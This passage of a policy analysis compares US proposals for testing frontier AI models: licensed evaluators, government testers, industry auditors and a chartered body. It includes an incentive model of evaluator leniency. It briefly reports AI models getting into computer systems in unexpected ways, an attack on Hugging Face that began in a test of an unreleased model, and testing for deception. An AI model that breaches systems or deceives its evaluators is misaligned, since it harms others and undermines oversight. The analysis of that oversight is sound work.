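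Several states have also turned to private evaluators. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and finds that only Illinois's, SB 315, requires outside audits. A Virginia law deals with independent evaluators but imposes no requirements. By July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed SB 315 among the state laws the FRONTIER Act would displace.

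California's SB 813 took the idea of regulatory markets furthest. As introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over harm their models caused. The 2025 version of AB 1405, a more modest California bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

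SB 813 would reward certified developers with legal protection, which would attract them without forcing anyone to take part. But it would also make lenient certifiers more valuable, because developers would get the same protection whether the test was easy or hard. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Few organisations would risk assessing a frontier model without some protection, but this protection is so broad that the threat of a lawsuit would give evaluators almost no reason to be careful.

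### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

Developers that can choose their evaluator can get lenient testing without bribing anyone. They can ask each candidate about its methods before signing a contract, or decline to renew the contract of one that demands expensive changes. Evaluators would soon learn which practices lose customers. Gujarat's factory auditors worked under the same incentive, and many of them reported false readings.

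The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licences to prevent this. An evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and the under secretary would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It would also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. For the yearly compliance audits, the bill bans payments that depend on the result and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The bill leaves most of the equivalent rules for licensed evaluators to the under secretary.

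A simple calculation shows how strong the threat of losing a licence has to be. Suppose an evaluator has *n* clients that each pay it the same amount, and one of them will leave unless the evaluator softens a finding. If it refuses, it loses that client. If it gives in and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all *n* clients. With *q* as the chance that this happens, it makes more money by refusing only if

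*q > 1/n*

An evaluator with ten clients will refuse if the chance of losing its licence is above 10%. With two clients, the chance has to be above 50%. With one client, even certain loss of the licence is not enough, because refusing costs the evaluator just as much as getting caught.

Probably no more than a dozen frontier AI companies would be large enough to need a licensed evaluator. If six evaluators divided 12 clients equally, each would have two, and the government would have to catch more than half of all softened findings to deter evaluators from softening them. Adding evaluators to increase competition would make the problem worse. If a single evaluator had all 12 clients, the government would have to catch only more than about 8% of softened findings, and the clients could not threaten to go elsewhere.

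The calculation leaves out honesty, professional pride and the value of a good reputation, all of which help. It also leaves out the main advantage of having several evaluators, which is that one may notice a danger the others have missed. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer choose its evaluator. The government could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, which would keep that advantage and prevent developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

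The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked for clearer auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how independent the evaluators are, so Congress would at least have a regular warning if the market was failing.

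The under secretary would also need enough staff to tell good evaluators from bad ones. The bill lets the under secretary charge developers for the cost of a public register, but not for the much harder work of licensing and supervising evaluators. Congress would have to fund that work, so a regulatory market can depend on yearly appropriations as much as a government tester does.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

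In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that its measures include internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

Officials met the signatories on December 3 to discuss how to carry it out. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for monitoring their models, partly to keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and would "aim" to have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance.

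Oddly, under these dates each auditor would start work up to a month before the company had to have minimum standards for the auditor to check. Six companies would also be looking for qualified auditors at once, with only four weeks to find them. Some may extend contracts with evaluators they already use.

The accord has three advantages. It could start within weeks, whereas the FRONTIER Act would take at least 18 months to produce its first compulsory assessments. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable licence is issued. Meta signed the accord, although it opposes an industry-wide standards body. A board committee may listen more closely to an auditor than engineers under pressure to release a model would.

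But each company chooses its auditor, pays it and writes the standards the auditor applies. This makes the audits less independent than those in Gujarat, where the government at least set the pollution limits. If an auditor found a serious problem, the company could dismiss it without breaking the law. The accord might still be useful if the companies published the auditors' reports, since outsiders could then compare them.

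### Four arrangements and five yardsticks

The table compares the three alternatives with a chartered private body. The government column assumes mandatory access, as in the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, and the licensed evaluator column follows the FRONTIER Act. The last column assumes a charter with a levy, compulsory testing before release, and an oversight agency that must approve any order to block a model.

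| Yardstick | Government tester | Licensed evaluators | Auditors under the Accord | Chartered private body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | Strong: release can depend on the government's recommendations | Medium: the law guarantees access, but no evaluator has to approve a release | Weak: companies can ignore or dismiss the auditor | Strong, if the agency acts on bad results |
| Secure funding | Weak with yearly appropriations, strong with fees | Medium: developers have to pay someone, but can change evaluators | Weak: the company controls the contract | Strong: developers owe the levy by law |
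| Technical skill | Medium: Britain's record is good, but US pay is low | Medium: several specialised teams, but few qualified people | Uncertain: depends on whom each company hires | Potentially strong: market salaries, but no record yet |
| Handling secrets | Strong: officials have clearances and secure buildings | Weak to medium: every evaluator needs its own clearances and security | Weak for classified work | Medium: needs the government to clear its staff |
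| Accountability to the public | Medium: Congress and courts can intervene, but much stays classified | Medium: developers publish redacted reports | Weak: no law requires disclosure | Medium: depends on what the charter makes it publish |

A few of these ratings could easily change. The government's rating for power depends on the bill. Under Warner's, it would be medium at best, because the NSA could demand a model but not stop its release. Its rating for funding depends on whether Congress copies the fees in Jayapal's framework. With fees and higher pay, a government agency could match a chartered body in both areas.

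Accountability is the hardest to rate. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers the NSA, but the agency can withhold classified records, and most of its findings about a dangerous model would be classified. The FRONTIER Act exempts the assessments that evaluators send to the government from FOIA but requires developers to publish redacted versions on their websites, so the public could well learn more from the private evaluators than from the NSA. A charter could require similar publication, with the oversight agency deciding what to redact.

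The four arrangements can also work together. A national laboratory could test models for weapons risks while licensed evaluators looked for deception, and a chartered body could assign the evaluators and collect the money to pay them. Congress would have to say who is responsible when the testers disagree. Otherwise, each could assume that another had checked the model.

### After the November elections

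*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats in the elections of November 3, 2026. Democrats take control in January. Bills that Congress has not passed by then expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Who would test | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
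| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | NSA | Published text, without a bill number |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | NSA | Introduced November 10, in House committees |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and outside testers | Principles published October 7, no bill text |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | New federal authority | Framework released October 1, not introduced |
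| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Licensed evaluators | Introduced July 23, in House committees; Trahan is revising it |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | Shared with lawmakers in the autumn |

Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan began rewriting it without him. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would require more incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

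They differ mainly on state laws. The original bill would permanently stop states from imposing their own rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's November 19 outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one. She has not released the full text.

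As introduced, the bill would override Illinois's audit requirement as soon as it became law, but the first federal audits would not be due for a year. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Developers would prefer a single set of rules, and they reasonably argue that 50 different audit systems would waste the time of the few people qualified to run them.

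Democrats are also preparing other bills. Ted Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting one on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). His AI Kill Switch Act, which is in the House Homeland Security Committee, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, so it apparently would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

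In the Senate, Cantwell may become chair of the Commerce Committee, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) names Warner as a possible chair of the Intelligence Committee. As chair, each could hold hearings on a government testing plan. Private evaluators also have supporters in both parties. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Commerce Committee, told reporters he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat from Silicon Valley, thinks outside auditing could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates both support it.

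None of these plans can become law with Democratic votes alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join the 56 Democrats. Trump has resisted measures he thinks could slow the industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill.
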